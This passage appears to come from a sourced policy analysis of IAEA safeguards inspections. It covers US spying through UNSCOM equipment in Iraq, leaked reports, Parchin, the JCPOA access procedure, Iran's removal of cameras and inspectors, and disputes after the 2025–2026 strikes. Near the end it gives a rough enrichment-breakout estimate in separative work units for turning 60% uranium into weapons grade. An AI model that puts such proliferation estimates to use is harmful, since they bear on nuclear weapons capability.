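Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the United States also spied through UNSCOM's camera system without telling Ekeus or Butler. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi arms plants and laboratories, and inspectors had been driving out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began transmitting the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Most of these messages had nothing to do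 with banned weapons. US officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections, but took it because they thought discovery was unlikely.

In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the security services' radio traffic, and said UNSCOM had asked for it. When the story of the hidden antennas appeared in March, the administration wouldn't confirm or deny it. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

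Gellman based his account of the antennas on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus found the story hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. But in 2002 he accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections, and said they had tried to find out where Saddam Hussein was (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002). His accusation strongly supports the general charge of spying, since he had run the inspections and had no obvious reason to help Iraq, but it doesn't confirm the story about the antennas.

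The intercepts may also have helped American bombers. The United States and Britain attacked Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left. US officials conceded to TIME that the hidden devices had recorded information that could help identify bombing targets, though they described the help as modest. A government that fears inspections will help an enemy choose bombing targets can fairly cite this case.

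The disclosures badly damaged an inspectorate that was already failing. Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years, including at presidential sites, and had banned its inspections and monitoring months before the newspapers reported the eavesdropping. After the bombing, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. Iraq rejected UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, and inspectors didn't return until late 2002.

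UNMOVIC had rules to prevent a repeat. The UN recruited inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, which could supply intelligence but expect none in return, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that intelligence "must be a one-way street". Only he and one intelligence officer received what governments sent, the Washington Institute reported. The United States nevertheless pushed for the right to send its own experts with the inspection teams.

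Recruiting inspectors directly only partly solves the problem. Ekeus pointed out that UNSCOM's borrowed staff had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff. Such duties won't stop an intelligence officer whose government has ordered him to break them. Direct recruitment also doesn't prevent tampering with equipment. The IAEA employs its own inspectors, but governments help to develop its instruments, so a host has good reason to examine a camera before inspectors install it.

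### Leaked reports and an old server

The IAEA's known failures are less serious but more frequent. The Director General regularly sends the Board confidential reports on Iran, and journalists often see them almost at once. In June 2026 AFP saw one that called the lack of access to Iranian sites a "proliferation concern". Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister denounced the report as a tool of political pressure, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. The agency's general reports also leak. The IAEA marked *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) "For official use only", but anyone can read it on a law blog.

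It is rarely clear who leaked a report, because the agency sends it to dozens of governments and any of them can pass it on. Article 15's duty of confidentiality binds only the agency. The leaked reports mostly contain conclusions and totals, such as the size of Iran's uranium stock, rather than the shape of a rotor or the plan of a vault. Fewer people see a plant's detailed design information than see a report to the Board, so the leaks don't show that designs are equally exposed. But repeated leaks in the press will make it hard for a host to trust the agency with other information.

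In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. The agency said the details came from an old server it had shut down some time before (DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012)). Nobody had wiped the server, according to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012). RFE/RL reported that the hackers wanted the experts to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's Dimona reactor, and that they threatened to publish more personal details if the killing of Iranians linked to the nuclear programme continued.

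Yukiya Amano, then Director General, was confident that the hackers had taken no sensitive inspection data. The hackers then published more material to prove they could get such data, and the agency declined to comment (The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*). A Western diplomat also thought the first batch contained nothing about confidential work, according to the Otago Daily Times. The theft isn't known to have harmed any inspected state, but leaving data on a discarded server was careless for an agency that promises a stringent confidentiality regime.

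The IAEA also complained in 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and Iran called the complaint defamatory, according to *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an article copied from Wikipedia. If the complaint is true, other intelligence services may have obtained such documents too.

### Iran's accusations

Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Israel killed more when it attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Three days before that attack, Iran's Fars news agency quoted an unnamed intelligence source who said that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel. The source said the agency had also given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated (TASS, *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*). Fars said the proof was in a secret Israeli archive that Iranian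 intelligence had obtained. Iran's intelligence minister had announced that Iran had seized Israeli files but offered no evidence (Gambrell, 2025, *Iran claims without evidence that it took Israeli nuclear files*).

The documents that Iranian outlets then published don't support the accusation. They were mostly personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the IAEA, Merav Zafary-Odiz (Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*). Iran International reported that in an alleged letter from 2016, she asks Grossi for a meeting. He didn't run the IAEA until December 2019, and she was writing to him as chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, according to JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*. An Iranian outlet also claimed that a man called Ali, who had exchanged emails with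 her about a university panel, represented the IAEA, but nobody has substantiated this. To support the accusation, Iran would need to publish something like one of its own confidential letters, found in Israeli files, with evidence that the IAEA had supplied it.

In September 2025 Iranian media showed private photographs of Grossi with his family, which they said came from Israeli intelligence. Iran's intelligence ministry said the pictures proved that Israel spies "on everyone", including the head of the IAEA, Iran International reported. If the photographs are genuine, they suggest that Israel was watching Grossi, but they don't show that he was helping it. They also point to a more believable danger, that Israel could steal inspection data without help from anyone at the agency.

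Grossi's public reply was limited. JNS reported that he said the stolen material probably concerned Israel's Soreq research centre, which the IAEA inspects. This might explain why Israeli files mention the agency, but it doesn't address the charge that the IAEA passed on Iran's letters.

Israel could also have learned some of the names elsewhere. In March 2007 the Security Council listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi in a public sanctions resolution. Fakhrizadeh's entry included the IAEA's request to interview him and Iran's refusal. Assassins killed him in 2020. Abbasi survived a bomb in 2010, and Israel killed him in 2025. Publicly linking Fakhrizadeh to the IAEA's request was a real harm of inspection, even though it involved no leak to Israel.

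The locations of the main bombed sites weren't secret either. Attackers would have gained more from knowing which rooms held enriched uranium. Inspectors may know that, but Iran's published documents don't show that anyone at the IAEA told Israel. In a letter to Grossi on the day of the attack, published in the IAEA's *INFCIRC/1301* (2025), Iran complained about his response to its repeated warnings that its sites were under threat. An anonymous Tehran analyst, writing for the Stimson Center in 2025, attributed Iran's break with the IAEA to the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and its perceived political bias, and didn't mention leaked inspection data.

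The accusation continued on 6 November 2026, when Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Grossi had given information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The public evidence doesn't prove this, though an outsider can't rule it out because a well-run intelligence operation leaves little trace.

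### When an enemy suggests the questions

Governments also pass intelligence to the IAEA, which needs it to find places that a state hasn't declared. According to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992), the inspectors' success in Iraq had always depended on tips such as a defector's account or a satellite photograph. The Iraq Inquiry records that Blix said inspectors needed outside intelligence in such a closed society, but had to analyse it critically.

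The inspected state may therefore see an IAEA question as an enemy's question. Suppose Israel tells the agency that Iran once kept nuclear equipment in a certain warehouse. The agency asks Iran about the building without naming its source, and Iran guesses that the information came from Israel. If Iran explains that the warehouse stores missiles, it has to worry that the answer will reach the Israeli air force, but if it refuses to explain, it looks like it is hiding nuclear work.

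Intelligence from a hostile state can be right or wrong. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors later found man-made uranium particles there and at two other undeclared places. A laboratory can check such a result regardless of Israel's motives. Before the 2003 war, American officials wrongly claimed that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges. UNSCOM and the IAEA had already investigated identical tubes in the 1990s, and experts had ruled out that use, according to SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*.

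The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that Blix's one-way rule was a mistake. If inspectors tell a government what they found, it can learn which of its sources are reliable and send better tips. The institute wanted a controlled procedure for sharing only relevant information, which it distinguished from using inspections to gather unrelated intelligence. The argument is convincing for Iraq, where the Security Council had ordered disarmament. Sharing findings is riskier under ordinary safeguards, because a host will cooperate less if it knows its answers go back to a hostile intelligence service.

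Even a strict one-way rule can't fully prevent this at the IAEA. The agency reports its findings to the Board, whose members include governments that supply intelligence. If a government tips off the agency about a building and later reads in a report that inspectors found uranium there, it learns that its source was right.

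## How did Iran limit inspectors and cameras before June 2025?

Iran's accusations of spying came late in a dispute over access that began in 2003, a few months after an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Over the next 22 years, Iran restricted military sites, camera recordings and individual inspectors. It sometimes cited military secrecy, but more often said that the IAEA was asking for more than Iran had promised, or that Iran was responding to sanctions and hostile votes.

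### Military sites from 2003

Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006. In those years it admitted inspectors to some military sites, usually as a goodwill gesture and sometimes after a delay. Iran razed the buildings at Lavisan-Shian, a defence ministry research site in Tehran, before inspectors arrived in June 2004. It said the ministry had to return the land to the city. The agency found no nuclear material in its samples, but warned that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect.

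In 2005, inspectors twice visited Parchin, a huge complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. They took samples in a limited number of buildings and found nothing unusual. Neither visit included the building that the agency later asked about.

In September 2005 the agency told the Board that it needed access beyond the safeguards agreement and the protocol, including to "certain military owned workshops". Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, points out that nobody had defined these extra measures precisely, and that a Board resolution couldn't make them binding without the Security Council. In February 2006 the Board sent the matter to the Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol. The Council's resolution of June 2010 reaffirmed that Iran had to give access without delay to every site, person and document the agency requested, and its wording allowed no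 exemption for military sites.

Iran also argued that the agency should deal only with nuclear material, and that checks on non-nuclear activities were legally unjustified, including in a note reprinted in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran's safeguards agreement does refer only to nuclear material, so this is a serious objection to inspecting explosives tests that use no uranium. Goldschmidt responds that a weapons programme would probably involve the military, so access must include military bases, and managed access can protect anything irrelevant to the inspection.

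### Parchin

The dispute over Parchin concerned a large steel cylinder. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) cites information from member states that Iran installed the cylinder in 2000 and then put up a building around it. The cylinder was apparently a chamber for containing detonations of up to 70 kg of high explosive. It would suit hydrodynamic experiments, in which engineers use explosives to compress a metal stand-in for a bomb's core and record whether the metal collapses evenly.

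In February 2012, the agency asked for access to the building at Parchin. Iran answered that Parchin was a military site that inspectors had already visited, and that the two sides should first agree on a procedure for all the open questions. They held ten rounds of talks on this between January 2012 and May 2013 without reaching agreement. During this period, satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and letting large amounts of liquid run out of it. The workers also demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

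Iran agreed to a visit in July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal. That April its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had declared that no inspectors would enter military sites, so the negotiators had to find ways around this (*IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*). At Parchin, Iranians wiped the surfaces for samples themselves. The agency says it made sure that the samples came from the right location and kept them under its own chain of custody. Amano, then Director General, vouched for their authenticity in Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015).

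On 20 September 2015 Amano and his head of safeguards walked through the building at Parchin. They saw no chamber, but noticed signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and an incomplete ventilation system. It was the agency's first visit to Parchin in a decade, according to *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site* (Murphy, 2015).

Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratory found no trace of explosives or their ingredients, and new satellite images supported the earlier indications that a large cylinder had been there in 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence didn't support Iran's account. The samples also contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be chemically processed. The agency considered these too few to show that nuclear material had been used there.

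Critics objected that Iran had in effect inspected itself. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank that opposed the nuclear deal, complained that the agency had only "observed remotely" (FDD, 2016). This is a real weakness, because someone watching from a distance can confirm that a cloth touched the agreed wall but can't tell how firmly it was pressed, or decide on the spot to wipe a dusty ledge that nobody had thought of. Amano answered critics by saying that the process met the agency's standards (RFE/RL, *IAEA Says Iran Took Samples At Military Site*, 2015).

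The results suggest that Iran didn't swap the samples, since it would presumably have made sure the replacements contained explosives residue to match its story. But residue could also be missing because the site had been carefully cleaned or the swipe samples carelessly taken. Heinonen (2016), in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities*, asked where the two particles had come from, and noted that US officials thought they were probably linked to past weapons work.

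The delay hurt verification more than having Iranians take the samples did. Iran had about 43 months between the first request and the sampling, and after the rebuilding an IAEA inspector might have found no more than the Iranians did. The agency assessed that the work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there.

Iran objected on security grounds to questions about its computer models of explosions, saying that the work had strong conventional military uses and that it was therefore "not in a position to discuss" it. It was more flexible about workshops where engineers had allegedly made parts for a nuclear missile warhead. It showed the IAEA short videos of three of them, and two weeks later invited inspectors to the two that were still operating. The inspectors confirmed that these were the workshops described in the intelligence, but did not confirm what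 had been made there.

In December 2015 the agency reported that Iran had coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and had done some modelling until 2009. The Board then closed the investigation. Nobody has publicly established what happened to the cylinder.

### The 24-day clock

The negotiators of the July 2015 deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), wanted to prevent another stand-off of that length. Iran agreed to apply its additional protocol again, with its 24 hours' notice. The deal added a procedure for undeclared places that Iran was reluctant to open. The agency first had to explain its concern and ask Iran to clarify, and this stage had no deadline. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, which started the clock:

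- Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to settle the question.
- If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had up to 7 days to advise what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes.
- Iran then had 3 days to do it.

The five-vote threshold meant that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. The deal barred access requests aimed at interfering with Iranian military activities, but it didn't exempt military sites. If Iran still refused on day 24, the other parties could start a separate dispute process that might bring back UN sanctions.

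Opponents of the deal said that 24 days was enough to remove the evidence. Its defenders answered that nobody can clean up uranium so thoroughly. Two later cases in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) support the defenders. At Turquzabad, the warehouse site that Israel had named, Iran began scraping the ground in early November 2018. Inspectors still found several types of uranium particle there in February 2019. At Varamin, which the agency believes was a small uranium-processing plant, Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, and samples taken 16 years later contained particles consistent with that work. (Iran denies that either place had nuclear material, and says that saboteurs may have planted the particles at Turquzabad.)

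At Lavisan-Shian, however, samples taken in 2004 showed no nuclear material, although the agency now assesses that Iran once drilled flakes from a disc of uranium metal there and treated them chemically. We also hear only about the clean-ups that failed. The defenders are therefore mostly right about a plant that handles large amounts of uranium, where dust gets into the soil and drains, but less so about a small experiment. Their argument is weak for work without uranium, since a crew could cut up an explosives chamber and drive it away in much less than 24 days, though satellites might photograph the trucks.

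The 24-day clock also started only if someone invoked the procedure. In 2020 Iran refused access to Varamin and another undeclared place for about seven months, saying the agency's questions relied on fabricated Israeli intelligence. Nobody is known to have used the procedure, and Iran and the agency settled the matter directly that August. The United States had left the deal in 2018, so the Europeans no longer had the American vote they needed to reach five.

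### How an IAEA camera works

The agency's current camera model has a housing that reveals tampering, and its long-lasting batteries keep it recording if the host cuts the power. Inside the housing, a second protected unit holds the optical sensor and the secret keys, and has its own intrusion detector.

The camera gives each picture a digital signature, a number calculated from the image and a secret key. If someone alters the image, the signature no longer matches. The camera also encrypts its pictures, so a thief who steals the memory card can't view them. The IAEA describes three layers of such protection. The camera either sends its data to the agency or stores the data until inspectors come to review it, depending on what the state permits.

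These measures protect the recording against forgery, but they can't stop the host from destroying or withholding the card. If the host hands it over two years later, the agency can still trust the pictures, but it learns nothing from them until then.

### Recordings kept in Iran

Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could follow the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards don't cover. The IAEA verified that Iran carried out its commitments from January 2016 until May 2019, when Iran began abandoning them step by step in response to the American withdrawal (IAEA, 2023). Nuclear Engineering International reports that in December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law called the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests". On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures.

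The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a stopgap agreed between Iran and the agency. The extra cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant would keep running. Inspectors could service the equipment every three months, but the recordings had to stay in Iran under seal. According to Iran's state news agency, IRNA (2021), a spokesman for the country's atomic energy organisation stressed that the IAEA could not see the contents. An Iranian envoy later said that the IAEA would get no access unless the nuclear deal was fully restored (Tasnim, *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*).

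Iran withheld the camera recordings mainly to trade them for sanctions relief, rather than to protect secrets. This was still much better for the IAEA than switching the cameras off, because the agency could use the recordings to reconstruct the missing period if diplomacy succeeded.

Iran also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires it to send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. Iran said the rule was one of the deal's voluntary measures. The agency replied that it was part of the subsidiary arrangements of the ordinary safeguards agreement, which neither side can change alone. The agency has the better legal argument. By 2023 Iran had announced sites for new reactors without sending their preliminary designs, and promised only to provide them "in due time".

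### The damaged cameras at Karaj

On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack hit a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel. It removed the IAEA's four cameras and didn't show them to inspectors until 4 September. An IAEA report seen by Bloomberg (2021) said one camera was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records, but Grossi doubted that the unit had simply vanished.

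On 12 September 2021, Iran agreed that inspectors could service their equipment and replace its storage media. They did so everywhere except Karaj, where guards kept them out on 26 September. In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the Director General called the refusal contrary to the agreed terms. Iran said it had refused because the September agreement had never included Karaj, and because its security and judicial authorities were investigating whether "terrorists have used the Agency cameras to launch an attack" (IAEA, 2021).

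Grossi called the suspicion "absurd" because the cameras were tamper-proof and could not send data from the site, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021). No public evidence links the cameras to the attack. But a host country doesn't have to rely on the IAEA's assurances about what is inside a sealed camera, especially after American technicians hid antennas in monitoring equipment in Iraq, as Gellman reported. Grossi said that other countries routinely check cameras before installation (Iran International).

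Iran and the agency settled the dispute on 15 December. The agency agreed to give Iranian security and judicial officials a sample camera and its technical details to examine four days later, with inspectors present, and to install new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month (IAEA, December 2021). Providing a sample was a sensible answer to the security objection, but a host also has to make sure that the installed cameras are identical to the sample. It could do this by choosing the sample at random from the batch.

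Cameras returned to Karaj in December 2021, but the agency couldn't rule out that Iran had made parts there while they were gone. It could no longer fully reconstruct Iran's output of rotor tubes or of bellows, the flexible joints that connect sections of a rotor. It still hoped to check Iran's eventual declarations against recordings from its other cameras.

### Twenty-seven cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for failing to explain the uranium particles at undeclared sites. Thirty members voted for the resolution and only Russia and China voted against (The New Arab, *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras*). The same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the equipment not covered by its safeguards agreement, including 27 cameras. About 40 cameras covered by the agreement would stay (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*).

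When Iran removed the cameras, it said they were voluntary and called the Director General's report on the particles hasty and unbalanced. This time it didn't cite any danger from the cameras. Grossi warned that Iran could now make new centrifuges and take them to unknown places, but the agency didn't accuse Iran of breaching the safeguards agreement by removing the cameras (The Iran Primer, *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*).

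The agency thought it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent if the cameras were back within three to four weeks and the old recordings stayed under seal. The cameras stayed off for much longer. In the spring of 2023, after a joint statement promising cooperation, Iran let the agency install some cameras at workshops in Esfahan but again withheld the recordings. That September, the agency proposed installing cameras at the Natanz workshops and running a limited number of consistency checks on the stored data. Iran called the proposals "not acceptable" and offered no alternative.

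### The inspectors Iran sent away

On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, having recently done the same with another. A diplomat told AFP that eight inspectors were affected, including French and German nationals. Iran's safeguards agreement lets it object to any inspector at any time, and Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, conceded that the step was "formally permitted". But he said it removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran, who had unique knowledge of enrichment technology.

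Eslami, Iran's atomic energy chief, reportedly said Iran removed the inspectors because they came from three European countries that had behaved harshly towards Iran. He didn't claim that any of the inspectors had spied or mishandled information. The IAEA called it extreme and unjustified to punish inspectors for what their governments had said.

Iran answered that 119 inspectors remained on its list and that it had approved eight new ones in October. If AFP's figure is right, Iran had removed only 6 or 7% of the names, so the agency still had inspectors to send. But that percentage understates the loss, because an inspector who has visited the same cascade hall for years will notice a new pipe that a newcomer would miss, and newly approved inspectors can't quickly replace that experience. Grossi warned Eslami in writing that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, which is the test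 for taking repeated refusals to the Board. Eslami replied in November that the warning had no legal basis, but that he was "exploring possibilities" to meet the request.

### The missing centrifuge count

To count all of Iran's centrifuges, inspectors needed to know how many the workshops had made and how many had broken, as well as how many stood in the declared halls. In September 2022 Grossi told the Board that "considerable challenges" would remain even if Iran restored the deal and handed over its recordings (The Jewish Press, 2022). The agency would have to establish whether the recordings up to June 2022 were complete and accurate, then find another way to cover the period after that.

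In its quarterly reports of 2024, and again in May 2025, the IAEA said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate, and could not re-establish it. The agency could still ask Iran for factory records and compare them with purchases of materials, but it would rely heavily on documents Iran had written.

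A small error in the count could matter a great deal, because Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60%. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by that point. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. To turn 60% uranium into one significant quantity at 90%, leaving waste at 20%, takes about 62 units. Analysts credit Iran's IR-6 centrifuge with roughly 5 units a year, and Iran runs it in cascades of up to 174 machines. One such cascade would therefore need about

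62 / (174 × 5) × 365 ≈ 26 days,

ignoring start-up time and losses. It would use less than 50 kg of the 60% uranium. A hidden hall with a single cascade would be enough, and 174 machines are few compared with the many thousands that Iran had already installed.

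## Can a state refuse inspectors because its sites were bombed?

After Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants on 13 June 2025, Iran changed its case for keeping inspectors out. It now argues mainly that inspections could help its enemies bomb it again.

### From the first strikes to the Cairo arrangement

On 12 June 2025, the day before the attack, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material. It also found, under the agreement's Article 19, that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. That day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. The agency cancelled the visit when the bombing started, and it still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

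The United States joined the strikes on 22 June, and they ended on 24 June. The IAEA says it stopped its field work itself for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. Both sides therefore accept that inspections can pause during an attack, but they disagree about what Iran had to do once the strikes ended.

On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions are met. According to UN News (2025), Grossi replied that a domestic decision didn't alter Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August Iran proposed a "new Arrangement". The agency would request visits to undamaged plants "on a case by case basis". Iran would report on the damaged ones within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the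 two sides would then negotiate what came next. This draft would have allowed Iran to refuse every inspection.

Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025. According to the IAEA, Iran agreed to report on the bombed plants and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". The agency would keep giving notice of visits to undamaged plants, and technical staff would review how to inspect each facility. The arrangement left both sides' legal rights and duties unchanged.

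The Cairo arrangement didn't settle who would make the final decision on inspections. Within two days the agency announced visits to undamaged facilities in Tehran and Isfahan, but Iran at first opened only the Tehran research reactor and later admitted inspectors to several more sites. On 11 November Iran told the agency that any cooperation depended on a decision by its Supreme National Security Council. When the Board demanded more information on 20 November, Iran declared the arrangement terminated.

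Some inspections continued after the bombing, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. They had not visited any of the bombed facilities, and Iran had sent no report on those sites.

### A second war and a three-week deal

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped inspecting there. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June, but to no other site.

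Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed an interim deal on 17 June, which Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes as a 14-point memorandum of broad agreements in principle to end the war. Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the details, but it was unclear what access the deal required, and when. A later IAEA report, published in Persian as Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), summarises the clause on enriched uranium. It left the fate of the stockpile to a final agreement, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as one option. Iran could read this as a promise of access after a final agreement. Grossi's view was that the safeguards agreement already required access, with or without this clause.

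The deal collapsed before anyone had to settle the point. Trump declared it over on 8 July. On 19 July Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the United States had stopped honouring its commitments and that Iran was responding in kind. The agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at the Tehran research reactor and a nearby laboratory, but Iran didn't let inspectors in.

On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes.

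The IAEA's reports quote the Board's finding of non-compliance from its resolution of 12 June 2025. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, probably because the Board repeated it then. The earlier date also fits a joint statement by four Western governments, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), which says that the September vote completed a step the Board had postponed for more than a year. The original finding came before the bombing and concerned Iran's earlier failure to explain undeclared material, so the war can't excuse that failure.

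Inspectors went back to Bushehr from 12 to 15 September and did more work there in October. The IAEA reported on 13 November that Iran had provided no information on, or access to, any other declared facility. On 29 November Eslami, Iran's atomic energy chief, said the agency couldn't demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran had still not reopened the bombed sites in early December.

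### The uranium nobody can count

The agency most urgently wants to check the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% that it estimates Iran had on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the rest is an estimate based partly on operating records. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By the November report, more than ten times that amount had gone unchecked for 17 months.

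Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the June 2025 strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly using the entrance. Iran may also have moved some of the uranium. On the day of the first attack, Foreign Minister Araghchi wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and IAEA Director General Grossi reminded him that Iran must declare any transfer.

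Satellites can show some things without Iran's help. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026)). But satellites can't show whether a cylinder in a tunnel still contains uranium. Grossi said in November, "We cannot say where it is" (ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026)).

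### Iran's argument

Iranian officials have made their case piecemeal, in letters, speeches and interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. What inspectors learn at a threatened site can help an enemy strike it.
2. The IAEA can't prevent this.
3. Wreckage and unexploded munitions make the bombed sites unsafe to enter.
4. Iran may therefore put off its duties until the threats end.

### Could an inspection guide the next strike?

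Iran's mission in Vienna said on 18 November that information from inspectors could be used to target Iranian facilities, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). This is plausible even if every inspector is honest. An attacker would want to know which tunnel holds the uranium and whether the last bomb reached it. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's stockpile. The United States sits on the Board, so it would receive the locations through official channels.

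The Jewish Press replies in its editorial that transparency is the surest protection against attack. Iran's experience doesn't support this. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025, and the United States bombed it on 22 June. But keeping inspectors out didn't protect Iran either. Inspectors hadn't seen the bombed plants for more than eight months when the second war began.

The danger is therefore a good reason to limit what the agency reports, but a weaker reason to stop it from measuring the uranium. Inspectors could weigh the cylinders and tell the Board how much uranium they found, while only a few IAEA staff knew where it was. The Board would have to drop its request for locations, at least for a time. Iran would still have to trust those few people, and an enemy might find the uranium by following the inspectors' cars.

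### What can the IAEA promise?

The agency can promise confidentiality, but it can't guarantee that nobody will steal its files, and it can't prevent an air attack. Iran can also point to a recent case of carelessness by inspectors. After the May 2025 inspection at Fordow, two inspectors took some pages of the plant's design information to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's office on site. The pages partly described the plant's interior. The agency returned them on 26 May and expressed regret, but said that they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that no breach of confidentiality had occurred. In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors.

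There is no evidence that anyone used those pages to plan the American attack, which came four weeks after they were returned. But Iran had reason to be angry, because safeguards agreements let a state keep sensitive drawings on its own territory so that it doesn't have to rely on assurances that nobody misused them.

The condemnation Eslami demands wouldn't make the inspectors' notes any safer or another strike any less likely. Grossi told the Board on 13 June 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and he recalled resolutions that describe such attacks as violations of the UN Charter. Iran wants him to condemn the American and Israeli strikes directly, and it may be right that he should.

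The agency can't protect Iran or any other state from attack, but no safeguards agreement makes inspections depend on such protection.

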